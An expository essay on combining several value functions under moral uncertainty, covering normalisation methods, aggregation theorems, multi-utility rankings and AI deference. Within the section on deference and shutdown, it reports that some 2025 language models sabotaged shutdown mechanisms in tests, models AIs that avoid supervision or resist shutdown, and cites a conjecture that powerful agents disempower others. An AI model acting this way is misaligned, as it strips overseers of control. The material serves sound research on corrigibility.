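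The problem with the range is that it depends on only the two most extreme scores. Variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, depends on all of them. Suppose there are ten options. A two-level theory scores five of them 1 and five 0, while another theory scores one 1, one 0 and eight 0.5. Both have a range of 1, so the range method gives them the same value weight. Their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 0.5 and about 0.22. Equalising variance therefore gives the second theory a value weight about 2.2 times that of the first, which reduces the influence of two-level theories like absolutism.

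Supporters of variance say that it gives theories "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence get equal influence over decisions. Their first argument is that a function that scored every option the same would never affect a choice, so a function's distance from the nearest flat one is a natural measure of its influence. If each function is a point with a coordinate for every option, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Their second argument considers how much a tiny rise in credence in a theory would improve the agent's decisions, as measured by that theory, when the agent's other credences could be anything. Making this improvement equal for all theories also leads to equal variance. *Statistical normalization methods* derives the range method and two other measures of spread from different assumptions, but only variance follows from both arguments, and the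 paper endorses it tentatively.

Unlike the range, variance has the weakness that it depends on how one counts options. Suppose the assistant's credence in U1 has risen to 0.71, and clinics, parks and the even split are the only options it will ever have. On the original scales, U1 and U2 have the same variance, and clinics beat the split by 7.1 to 7. Now suppose the parks could go north or south of the river. Nobody minds which, but the list now has two entries that score 0 under U1 and 10 under U2. This leaves U2's scores less spread out than U1's, so U2's value weight rises by about 7 per cent. The split now wins by 7.15 to 7.1, only because an option that could not win was listed twice.

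MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a size, so that the northern and southern parks share the size that "parks" had before. *Statistical normalization methods* sets an option's size to the agent's prior probability of facing it, which makes the value weights depend on what the agent expected before it had any evidence. Some sensitivity of this kind is unavoidable. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, notes that if a method respects unanimity and lets no single function dictate, irrelevant alternatives and lying can both affect its results. Lying is not a concern with moral theories, but the residents of a city might lie if an AI asked them to state their value functions.

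Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, objects to any method that scales theories using only the spread of the values they assign. Suppose four options combine 0 or 10 units of pleasure with 0 or 10 units of beauty. The standard deviation of their values is 5 on a theory that counts only pleasure and about 7.1 on one that counts both. Equalising variance makes a unit of pleasure worth only 0.71 times as much on the theory that also counts beauty, and equalising ranges makes it worth half as much. But a person undecided between these two theories is quite sure about pleasure and has doubts only about beauty.

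### Shared judgements and epistemic norms

Riedener's example suggests another method, which is to find something the theories agree on and give it the same value under each. Two versions of utilitarianism may differ only over whether animals count. Since they agree about people, they can be put on a common scale by giving saving a human life the same value under both.

Agreement between two theories does not always yield an anchor, even when the theories are closely related. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues try to use this as an anchor for Annie and Betty, two people of the same age whom a drug would give nine more years each. Suppose a prioritarian theory counts the square root of the years a person lives.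 If the two are 16, saving one of them is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on this theory and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, saving one is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. The agreement therefore does not fix a value weight, because the weight changes with the age of the two people.

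An anchor can also make nearly every decision depend on one theory. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Suppose average happiness starts at 1, and one unit of total happiness is worth the same as one unit of average happiness. The policy raises the total by 6 billion and lowers the average by 0.5, so an agent should adopt it unless it is more than 99.99999999 per cent confident that the average is what counts. If the two views were instead made to agree about worlds of 10^100 people, almost every decision would depend on the average. Anchors work best when two theories differ on a single point, and much less well when they differ in how they add up value.

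Riedener turns to the general norms of belief for guidance on choosing value weights. Under these norms, an agent should, other things equal, prefer simpler sets of credences, avoid changing its mind more than new evidence requires, and keep its beliefs mutually supportive. Suppose an assistant has long valued only health and then finds evidence that green space matters in itself. The evidence doesn't suggest that it was wrong about health, so it should not change the value it assigns to health.

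When theories have less in common, how to compare their values depends largely on how the agent explains its earlier mistake. Someone who used to believe that only pleasure matters may start to take seriously a theory about keeping promises, helping people and not harming them. If they think they had always underestimated how bad it is to harm people, they should give helping the same value on both theories and count harm heavily on the new one. If they think they had overvalued kindness because they received little of it as a child, they should treat harm as equally bad on both theories and give helping less value on the new one.

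The norms can conflict, and Riedener offers no formula for balancing them. They also make value weights depend on an agent's history. Riedener accepts that two systems with the same credences in the same theories could still need different weights because they began with different beliefs. A developer therefore can't work out the weights from a list of candidate value functions and credences alone.

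### What Riedener's theorem proves

These methods all try to find the right value weights. Riedener also proves that an agent with a sufficiently orderly overall ranking of its options must already have value weights.

The theorem concerns lotteries over pairs, each made up of a theory that may be right and an outcome that may occur. Funding clinics, for instance, gives probability 0.6 to "U1 is right and clinics are built" and 0.4 to "U2 is right and clinics are built". The lotteries also include odder prospects, such as clinics if U1 is right and parks if U2 is right. That is roughly what the assistant gets when it asks before it acts. Riedener assumes that

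- each theory's ranking of ordinary lotteries satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms;
- the agent's overall ranking, which takes its uncertainty about the theories into account, satisfies them too;
- the overall ranking obeys a Pareto condition. Take two lotteries with the same credences in the theories. If they are equally good on every theory with nonzero credence, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all of those theories and better on some, it is better overall.

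It follows that there is a function u(i, x), which assigns a number to outcome x under theory i, such that

a is at least as good overall as b if and only if Σ a(i, x) · u(i, x) ≥ Σ b(i, x) · u(i, x)

where a(i, x) is the probability that lottery a gives to theory i being right and x occurring. For any single theory i, the same numbers reproduce that theory's own ranking. They are unique except for one zero point and one unit, which all the theories share.

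The value weights can therefore be worked out from the overall ranking. If the assistant judges parks and the even split equally good overall at credences of 0.6 and 0.4, then 4w = 4.2 + 2.8w, so w must be 3.5, and the same weight must apply to its other choices. Riedener then uses these weights to define comparisons of value across theories, so two differences in value are equal by definition if they count equally in the overall ranking. He says explicitly that he is choosing what such comparisons mean, not discovering what people meant by them all along.

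Riedener's theorem closely resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, but with theories in place of people. Harsanyi showed, roughly, that if the preferences of each person and of society satisfy the axioms, and society's preferences also respect unanimity, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

One well-known objection to Harsanyi's theorem does not carry over from people to theories. Suppose two people can either have 20 units of some good each or take a coin toss that gives 31 to one and 10 to the other. Each person expects 20.5 from the toss, so the Pareto condition favours it, but someone who cares about equality may prefer 20 each. Riedener finds no parallel reason to want an option to do equally well on every theory. This defence of the theorem is in tension with the case for equal say, which treats theories somewhat like citizens with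 a claim to influence.

The theorem excludes some attractive rules. For example, a cautious assistant might take the square root of each option's expected value under each function before averaging. With a credence of 0.5 in each function, clinics and parks then both score 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58. A coin toss between them has an expected value of 5 under each function and scores √5, or about 2.24. The assistant would rather toss a coin than choose either option, which violates independence. But as Riedener admits, somebody who likes this kind of caution can give up independence instead.

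The theorem does not determine which value weights are right or show that an agent must have a coherent overall ranking. It also covers only theories that themselves satisfy the axioms. Elsewhere in the book, Riedener extends the approach to incomplete rankings and explains what a credence in a theory means. The restriction to theories that satisfy the axioms is serious because a reasonable agent should have some credence in theories that violate them. Riedener concludes that the agent's overall ranking may then violate the axioms too, so doubt about the axioms is enough to keep them from binding every agent.

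### The sceptics

Several philosophers deny that any correct weights exist. James Hudson imagines someone unsure whether only pleasure has value or only self-realisation does. This person is sure that one of the two goods is worthless, so Hudson sees no common measure for them. John Broome says that averaging total well-being with well-being per person would be like averaging a distance and a speed. Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues more generally that if the numbers in a theory get their meaning only from how it ranks lotteries, and that ranking leaves the unit arbitrary, then it is meaningless to claim that one theory's unit is larger than another's.

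MacAskill and colleagues answer that this argument would rule out comparisons people make all the time. If animals have rights, killing one is a far more serious wrong than if they have none. A woman who used to think that stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong may now think it outrageous. These remarks could be only about rank, with stealing now lower on her list of acts, but rank does not explain why somebody might refuse factory-farmed chicken because eating it could be very wrong, even though they think it is probably fine and slightly better than going without.

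In a sharper case from Riedener, someone has 99 per cent credence that the welfare of all animals counts and 1 per cent credence that only human welfare does. They can either spare a million mammals long lives of agony or spare one person a hangnail. The two theories rank these options differently, but given the uncertainty, sparing the mammals is plainly the better choice. If comparisons across theories were impossible, there would be no grounds for preferring either option. Few sceptics accept that, and most recommend some other rule for choosing.

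This reply answers the charge of meaninglessness but barely constrains the weights. The hangnail judgement establishes only the undisputed point that sparing a person a hangnail, if only humans count, is worth less than about 99 times as much as sparing a million mammals their agony, if all animals count. A developer choosing between a w of 3 and a w of 4 for parks needs far more precise judgements, which people may not have.

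### Rules without a common scale

An agent can avoid value weights by acting on the theory in which it has most credence, a rule that philosophers call My Favourite Theory. The assistant would fund clinics because its credence in U1 is 0.6, and multiplying U2 by a million would not change its choice. But suppose two clinic sites are equally good under U1, and one is worse under U2 because building there would destroy a park. The rule treats the sites as equally good, which violates the Pareto condition. Letting U2 break ties fixes this case but violates continuity, because no gain under U2 could then make up for even the smallest loss under U1. Riedener's theorem shows that any repair that satisfies both the axioms and the Pareto condition must be a weighted sum.

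The rule's result also depends on how finely the assistant divides its theories. If it splits U1 into two versions, one that puts children first and one that does not, with credence 0.3 in each, then U2 becomes the most probable theory at 0.4 and the money goes to parks.

Following only the most probable value function can do lasting damage when new evidence changes which function that is. Suppose an assistant with credence 0.6 in U1 sells a park to extend a clinic, which gains 1 under U1 and loses 2 under U2. New evidence then raises its credence in U2 to 0.6, and it closes a clinic to plant a garden, which gains 1 under U2 and loses 2 under U1. Together the two decisions lose 1 under each function. With equal value weights, an assistant that maximised expected value would have refused both, since each is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. Gustafsson, who had earlier defended the rule with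 Olle Torpman, argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every theory the agent has any credence in. He finds the same problem in variance normalisation, so the problem is not a reason to prefer that method.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a moral parliament instead, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. If a simple majority decides, 60 delegates for U1 outvote 40 for U2 every time, and the parliament follows My Favourite Theory. The delegates therefore need a reason to bargain. Suppose that if they fail to agree, a lottery will fund clinics with probability 0.6 and parks with probability 0.4. This fallback is worth 6 under U1 and 4 under U2. The even split is worth 7 under both, so all the delegates would accept it. Multiplying U2 by 10 would not change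 their choice, because it would also multiply the value of the fallback.

Bargaining still uses value weights, but leaves them implicit. A standard theory of bargaining, due to John Nash, selects the agreement with the highest product of the delegates' gains over the fallback. If the delegates can also agree on lotteries, that agreement is a 20/21 chance of the even split and a 1/21 chance of clinics. An assistant that maximised expected value with w at 9/14, or about 0.64, would rate clinics and the split as tied for best, so it would accept that lottery too. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* makes the general point that, apart from ties, some weighted sum would choose any outcome that cannot be made better under one function without being made worse under another. The parliament's implied weights come from its fallback. If the city funded nothing when the delegates failed to agree, and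 that had a value of 0 under both functions, Nash's rule would choose the split for certain, whatever the credences were. A designer of such a parliament has to defend the fallback instead of the value weights, which does not seem easier.

### Weights in AI systems

By 2017, researchers had begun to bring moral uncertainty into AI, often to combine the values of different groups in a society. In 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman applied it to reinforcement learning. In simple simulated environments, they trained agents with credence divided among ethical theories. They too had to trade off reward functions with no common unit. One of their training methods equalised variance across the theories, and another gave each theory a budget of votes.

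Szabo and Modgil start from a procedure in which developers collect people's judgements about simulated dilemmas, infer reward functions from them and combine these functions in proportion to their support. Simulations leave out much of what a robot meets in use. A rule against vehicles in a park, for example, did not anticipate an ambulance. This is why Szabo and Modgil let credences vary with the action. In their formula, a number g(x, t), above 0 and at most 1, measures how well theory t can judge action x in the circumstances, and the new credence is

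c_x(t) ∝ g(x, t) · c(t)

Their firefighting robot begins with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, which judges acts by rules. For the insulin room, g is 0.1 for utilitarianism and 1 for deontology. Multiplying each credence by its g gives 0.06 and 0.4, which become 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to sum to 1. For the patient's room, g is 1 for both theories, so the credences remain 0.6 and 0.4.

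Szabo and Modgil also try a more cautious rule that takes the smaller of g and the original credence, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the insulin room. They score saving the insulin 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology, and saving the patient 0 and 3. The totals are 0.2 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient.

But the robot would save the patient even without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, because deontology gives that option a score of 3, which acts as a value weight. If that score were 1, the robot would save the insulin without the adjustment, by 0.6 to 0.4, and the patient with it, by 0.4 to 0.2. Szabo and Modgil set aside the question of how to assign these scores.

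When credences vary from action to action, the zero point of each theory's scale also matters. Suppose we add 3 to both deontological scores, so that saving the insulin scores 3 and saving the patient scores 6. This doesn't change how deontology ranks any options or lotteries. But the total for the insulin is now 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 and the total for the patient is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the robot saves the insulin and leaves the patient to die. A developer who adopts this method therefore has to justify a common zero for the theories as well as a common unit.

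## The view that several value functions should be kept apart

Averaging with credences and averaging with combined weights both give each option a single number. On a third view, an AI system with several candidate value functions should instead keep them as a list and rank one option above another only where the list supports it, even if the resulting ranking matches no single function.

One reason for the view is that some values may have no exchange rate. If the planning assistant cannot work out how many clinic visits a hectare of park is worth, that may be because no such number exists. Riedener, who defends expected value, concedes much of this. He suggests that when people cannot say exactly how much extra welfare would make up for an unfair distribution, their lack of a firm view may be "the intuition of the absence of a fact". The other reason is that some preferences do not fit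 any single function, so an AI that uses only one will misdescribe the people it serves.

Slightly improving one of two options can show whether they are equally good or have no exchange rate between them. Suppose a resident cannot choose between clinics and parks, and the city then adds a small garden to the clinics. If the two had been equally good, the resident would now prefer the clinics, so if the resident still cannot choose, they were not equally good.

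### Unanimity and majority

The cautious way to rank options without merging the functions is to require unanimity. Option A is better than option B only if A scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. With the original scores for the city's money, this leaves all three options unranked:

| Comparison | Higher on U1 | Higher on U2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics (10, 0) and parks (0, 10) | Clinics | Parks | Unranked |
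| Clinics (10, 0) and even split (7, 7) | Clinics | Even split | Unranked |
| Parks (0, 10) and even split (7, 7) | Even split | Parks | Unranked |

The rule ranks the even split above a wasteful split that scores 6 on both functions, and above a coin toss between clinics and parks, which has an expected value of 5 on both. Multiplying U2 by 10 or adding 50 to it does not change the ranking, because the rule never compares a U1 score with a U2 score, so nobody has to defend a value weight. But the rule also ignores credences, unless one of them is zero. An assistant with credence 0.99 in U1 is no more able to rank clinics against parks than one with credence 0.5.

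A majority vote among the functions ranks far more pairs, but it can produce a cycle. The three rankings that made Lockhart's rule go round in a circle do the same here:

| Option | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Parks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Schools | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Clinics beat parks on U1 and U3, parks beat schools on U1 and U2, and schools beat clinics on U2 and U3. The majority vote is therefore cyclic, even though each function ranks the options transitively. An equally weighted sum would give every option a total of 3, so all three would tie.

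A third rule counts A as at least as good as B if at least one function does. This rule compares every pair but breaks transitivity in a milder way. With the original U1 and U2, the wasteful split is at least as good as clinics (on U2), and clinics are at least as good as the even split (on U1), yet the wasteful split is worse than the even split on both. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the same contrast for an agent with one utility function and several probability distributions. Requiring all the distributions to agree gives transitive but incomplete preferences, while requiring only one gives complete but intransitive ones.

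### What the axioms leave when one goes

These rules are less arbitrary than they look, because dropping an axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four leads to rules of just this kind. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for incompleteness, which they credit to Shapley and Baucells and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Take a finite set of outcomes, and suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom, and rank every lottery as at least as good as itself. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

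p is at least as good as q if and only if Σ p(x) · u(x) ≥ Σ q(x) · u(x) for every u in U

where p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome x. The converse holds too. This is a multi-utility representation, and the preferences are complete exactly when a single function is enough. So an agent that gives up completeness and nothing else behaves like a committee that must be unanimous.

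*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves a version of the theorem for many infinite sets of prizes. It also shows that the set of functions is unique in a well-defined sense, although adding non-negatively weighted sums of its members to the set leaves the preferences unchanged. Unanimity between U1 and U2 is therefore the same as unanimity among all such sums of U1 and U2, which amounts to ruling out no value weight. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a standard continuity axiom no longer guarantees a representation by a set of utility functions when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions.

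A representation that allows intransitive preferences came later. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) showed that independence alone is enough to represent preferences by groups of utility functions, which they call coalitions. Lottery p is at least as good as q if every coalition contains at least one function on which p does at least as well. If preferences are also continuous and transitive, each coalition can be reduced to one function, which gives back the unanimity rule. If they are continuous and complete instead, any two coalitions must share a function.

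Majority voting among three functions fits this last description. Its coalitions are the three pairs, {U1, U2}, {U1, U3} and {U2, U3}. Any two of them overlap, but no function belongs to all three, which is why the vote can produce a cycle. Hara and colleagues proved that if complete, continuous preferences satisfying independence contain no strict cycles, the coalitions can be chosen to have a member in common. Whenever that member ranks p at least as high as q, no coalition can unanimously prefer q, so q cannot be strictly preferred. An agent that wants to rank every pair without cycles must therefore give one of its functions a veto.

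### Impossibility theorems in ethics

Perhaps no single function can score outcomes acceptably. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for this from a family of results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, needs four populations. The numbers here are only illustrative:

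- W1 has a million people with a very high welfare of 100.
- W2 has the same people at 101, plus a very large number of others at 1.
- W3 is as large as W2, with everyone at 2.
- W4 is as large again as W3's population and no larger, with everyone at 3.

Four principles seem hard to deny. Making everyone in W1 better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse, so W2 is at least as good as W1. Equality matters, so W3 is at least as good as W2 if the added group is large enough. W4 is better than W3, because everyone is equal in both and better off in W4. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so W1 is at least as good as W4. Together they imply that W4 is better than itself, so no function that assigns each population a number can satisfy all four.

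Eckersley thinks such conflicts already matter for software that allocates doctors' time or medical budgets. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts a price on a statistical life, and Britain's National Health Service counts quality-adjusted life-years. The theorems apply to both metrics. They also apply to objectives learned from people, because people's answers to a series of pairwise questions will contain the same conflict. A weighted compromise between total and average welfare has the problem in Hedden's example, where one can swamp the other.

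He proposes reading each impossibility theorem as a measure of how uncertain an AI ought to be. If the AI may leave pairs unranked, it must leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle unranked. Suppose it leaves only W1 and W4 unranked. It still ranks W4 above W3, W3 at least as high as W2, and W2 at least as high as W1. By transitivity, it then ranks W4 above W1, which contradicts the assumption that this pair is unranked.

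The second version gives the AI a probability distribution over complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the n principles in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/n or more. For the four populations, the AI must give some principle at least a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

This second result does not count against Bayesian value learning, which recommends something close to a probability distribution over complete rankings, although computing expected value also requires a scale. Only the version with unranked pairs departs from that view, and the theorem does not establish which pairs should be unranked. Some philosophers would give up one of the principles instead. Michael Huemer, for example, accepts that enough lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy population. Eckersley replies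 that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while there is so little consensus. That is a good argument against making the system certain of one answer, but a much weaker argument against giving it numerical value functions.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives that are certain will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives.

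### A range of value weights

Riedener's theory allows a position between one exact value weight and none. He drops completeness and keeps transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. He adds that some combination of a theory and an outcome must be at least as good as all the others, some combination must be at least as bad as all the others, and the two must differ. He also strengthens the Pareto condition. If all theories but one rank two options equally and the remaining theory leaves them unranked, the overall ranking must not rank them either.

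The result is a set 𝒢 of ways to assign values, each covering all the theories at once. Option a is at least as good overall as option b if and only if

Σ a(i, x) · G_i(x) ≥ Σ b(i, x) · G_i(x) for every G in 𝒢

where G_i(x) is the value of outcome x under theory i. Comparisons across theories become rough. Instead of holding that a difference under U2 is worth exactly three times a difference under U1, an agent may hold that it is worth at least once and at most five times as much.

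At the planning assistant's credences, the even split has the highest expected value for any value weight w on U2 between about 0.64 and 3.5. An assistant that accepts every w from 1 to 3 can therefore choose the split without settling on a weight. If the range runs from 1 to 5, the split still beats clinics at every w, but parks beat the split when w is above 3.5, so the assistant can rule out clinics but cannot rank parks against the split. Unlike plain unanimity between U1 and U2, this rule uses the credences.

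Danan and colleagues proved a similar result for people and society. If each person's preferences are complete but society's need not be, and society respects unanimity, then a set of weighted sums of individual utilities represents society's preferences.

The axioms exclude theories whose values cannot be compared at all with those of the others, and theories on which one value outranks any amount of another. Riedener considers these theories extreme and implausible. He also assumes that the credences are exact.

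Intransitive theories are harder to dismiss. In an example Riedener credits to John Broome, someone believes that when comparing two worlds we should look only at the total wellbeing of people who exist in both. Two people, Therese and Philine, might exist:

| World | Therese | Philine |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | does not exist |
| b | 1 | 3 |
| c | does not exist | 2 |
| d | 3 | 1 |

Therese is better off in a than in b, Philine is better off in b than in c and in c than in d, and Therese is better off in d than in a. So a is preferable to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a. A defender might reply that a compared with b is a different option from a compared with d. But if options can change with their alternatives, transitivity hardly rules anything out.

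### Helping a person who is torn

The multi-utility theorem concerns an agent's own preferences. Benavoli and colleagues use the same structure to represent the preferences of the person an AI is trying to help, and argue that an assistant that ignores this structure will end up avoiding human supervision.

They model assistance as a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends a message about it to another. The person's private information is her utility function and the random errors that make her boundedly rational. Her message is a set of choices between pairs of actions. The AI uses these choices to form a posterior over her utility function, then recommends an action x in place of the action o that she would otherwise take. In their example, a customer-service worker is about to refund a customer immediately (o), and the AI might suggest asking for the product back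 first (x). The AI can carry out x, do nothing and let o happen, or defer to the person, who then either allows x or switches the AI off and gets o. The AI's payoff is the person's utility.

Whether deferring is best depends on the AI's uncertainty and the person's reliability:

| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| AI certain of her utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
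| AI uncertain of her utility | Deferring is always best (or tied) | Deferring may be best |

Suppose the AI is certain that x is worth 7 and that doing nothing, o, is worth 6, and the person picks the worse option 20 per cent of the time. (In the paper, errors become rarer as the difference between the options grows.) Deferring is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, so the AI does better to act alone. Now suppose x is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Acting is worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 6. Deferring is worth 9.2 if x is good and 4.8 if it is bad, an average of 7, so the AI defers. If the person chose at random, deferring would be worth only 5.5 and the AI would do nothing. An AI therefore has to be uncertain to defer to a fallible person, but uncertainty alone is not enough.

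Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should not estimate utility with a model that gives only a single best guess. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, an AI with such a model never deferred. AIs using three approximations to the posterior did defer, with fairly small differences among them. The result also holds if the person cannot tell similar options apart and honestly reports this. It changes if communication carries a penalty, because an AI that is certain of her utility will then avoid supervision even when she never errs.

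Benavoli and colleagues next model the annotator who must choose between answers she cannot compare. They assume that she makes no errors but has two utility functions, and that when these conflict she forms a weighted sum, w·U1 + (1 − w)·U2, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. If w averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks clinics over parks whenever w is above 0.5, which happens about 69 per cent of the time, but she picks the even split over the wasteful one every time. At her average weight, the gap in weighted utility between the options is 1 in both cases.

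An AI that assumes she has one utility function will treat her reversals over clinics as errors. In the model, the size of these apparent errors depends on how much the two functions disagree about the pair. The AI judges her boundedly rational only because she had no option to decline to choose, and if it is certain of its estimate, it will never defer to her.

An AI can let a person answer that she cannot choose between options, and learn a list of utility functions from her answers. Benavoli and colleagues did this on a small artificial problem, where 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover two hidden functions, apart from differences that don't affect the choices. When the AI compares options by dominance across the list, no alternative dominates deferring to a rational person.

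This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, because "not dominated" means only that deferring is permissible, and acting alone may be permissible too. Benavoli and colleagues add a separate rule that the AI takes no action when its options are incomparable. Their argument against forced choices also assumes that the AI is certain of what it has learned. An uncertain AI might still defer, even with a single value function. There is therefore a strong case for asking better questions, but the theorems don't establish that safety requires incomplete preferences.

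An AI that keeps the functions apart can still use Bayes' rule, as they point out. It has an ordinary posterior over lists of functions rather than single functions, so it can be unsure what the person's two values are and still be sure that she has two.

### Giving one instruction priority

Benavoli and colleagues also use a list of functions to make one value outrank another. They have in mind language models of 2025, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in tests to finish a task. They want an AI that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown against instructions, that otherwise does its work well, and whose preferences about obeying are independent of its preferences about the task. Under the usual axioms, this independence makes the AI's utility the sum of one part for the shutdown instruction and another for the task.

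The first part has to depend on what the person has just asked for, because an AI with a fixed preference for being on would block the button, and one with a fixed preference for being off would press it. An AI that learns from choices without a record of the instruction will acquire a fixed preference for whichever state was chosen in most of the examples.

The bonus for obeying must also be larger than the total reward from the remaining tasks. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each completed task is worth 30. With three tasks left, the AI gives up 90 to gain 100, so it shuts down. With four, it would give up 120, so it resists. Any finite bonus fails if the list of tasks is long enough. An infinite bonus fails because the AI can no longer tell good work from bad, since infinity plus 30 is no larger than infinity plus 20.

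A lexicographic utility solves both problems by keeping the two parts as separate entries in an ordered list. It ranks options by the first entry and uses the second only to break ties. An AI with the list [obedience, task] always prefers to obey, and among obedient options it prefers the one that does the task better. These preferences violate continuity, so no single real-valued utility function can represent them over lotteries.

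The priority becomes awkward when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an AI with "do not kill" as its first entry might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier to put first, because the instruction is clear and engineers can plan for what happens afterwards. But the same difficulty could return if the AI has to consider the probability that it will receive the instruction. It would then give up any amount of useful work for a slightly better microphone, which would make it more likely to hear the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues leave the question of how to build such a system to future work.

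### Acting without one score

An AI still has to choose when its options are unranked. A minimal rule allows any option that no other available option beats on all functions. For the city's money, that allows clinics, parks and the even split but excludes the wasteful split. A stricter rule allows only options that are best on at least one function. On U1 and U2 alone, it excludes the even split, which is second on both. If every weighted sum of U1 and U2 counts as a function, the stricter rule allows the even split, because it is best when the two have equal weight.

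The rules also differ on a poor compromise. Suppose the only options are clinics, parks and a small split worth 4 on each function. The minimal rule allows the small split, because neither clinics nor parks beat it on both functions. But no weighted sum ranks it first, and tossing a coin between clinics and parks would be worth 5 on each function.

When several options remain, Eckersley suggests that the AI could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the remaining ones as equal, or do research to break the tie. None of these is ideal, and which is safe depends on the setting. For example, doing nothing is a poor choice for an AI that is steering a car. If the AI has probabilities over rankings, it can act when one option is, by some margin, more likely to be best than the next, and otherwise ask a person.

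Another approach is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest, a rule that machine learning researchers also apply to sets of reward models. Clinics and parks each have a lowest score of 0, and the even split has 7, so the AI splits the money. This rule always produces an answer, but it requires the functions to share a zero point and a unit, which brings back the comparisons between functions that the view is meant to avoid. For example, adding 50 to every U2 score doesn't change U2's ranking of the options, but the lowest scores become 10 for clinics, 0 for parks and 7 for the split, so the AI funds clinics instead.

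When preferences are cyclic, an AI can learn which option wins in each pair instead of scoring each option separately. Most reward models for language models are based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores, so they cannot represent a cycle. Suppose the city's residents divide equally among the three functions in the majority example, so that clinics beat parks, parks beat schools and schools beat clinics, each by two to one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even vote for every pair.

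A general preference model represents the pairs directly. In a simple version, each option i is a point (x_i, y_i) in a plane, and the log-odds that i beats j are

x_i · y_j − y_i · x_j

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as it should. If three points are spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next, and with a radius of about 0.9 it does so about two thirds of the time. In practice, a neural network produces the points from text and uses more dimensions.

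Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, uses the model to guide choices. It sets up a game between two policies, and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other, which always exists if policies may randomise. In the cycle of clinics, parks and schools, this policy chooses each with probability 1/3. In practice, training also penalises a policy for moving too far from the original language model.

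A policy can win every pairwise vote and still serve people's values poorly, because a vote does not record how much anyone cares. Suppose 60 per cent of residents hold U1 and 40 per cent hold U2. Clinics then beat both parks and the even split by 60 to 40, so the winning policy always funds clinics, even though the even split is worth 7 to everyone. Here the method gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory, and for the same reason. The method suits data in which cycles are common and strength of preference is unknown, but it ignores useful information when strength is known.

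### Can others exploit such an agent?

The best-known objection to incoherent preferences is the money pump. Suppose an assistant has the cyclic preferences of the majority vote (clinics over parks, parks over schools, and schools over clinics) and starts with a plan to build clinics. A contractor offers to change the plan to schools, then to parks, then back to clinics, each for a small fee. The assistant accepts every offer and ends up with its original plan, having paid three fees.

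A defender of cyclic preferences can answer that the assistant should look ahead. If it knows that the three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the deal, it will see that accepting the second eventually leads to clinics. It prefers schools to clinics, so it stops after the first trade, having paid once for something it wanted.

But an assistant that looks ahead can still lose money under another sequence of offers. The contractor first offers to guarantee the clinics for a fee, then to replace them with parks, and then to replace them with schools. Accepting any offer ends the deal. The assistant reasons backward from the last offer, where it would choose schools over clinics. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to schools, and it prefers parks to schools, so it would accept the parks. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to parks, and it prefers keeping the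 clinics and paying the fee, so it accepts the first offer. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept the clinics without paying.

The remaining reply is that the assistant could plan to refuse every offer and keep to that plan. This works, but at the last offer the assistant must turn down an option it prefers, so its preferences over pairs no longer explain what it does. Hara and colleagues note that preferences without strict cycles avoid strict money pumps, although for complete preferences this means giving one function a veto, as described above. Researchers have begun to check whether language models' own preferences contain such cycles.

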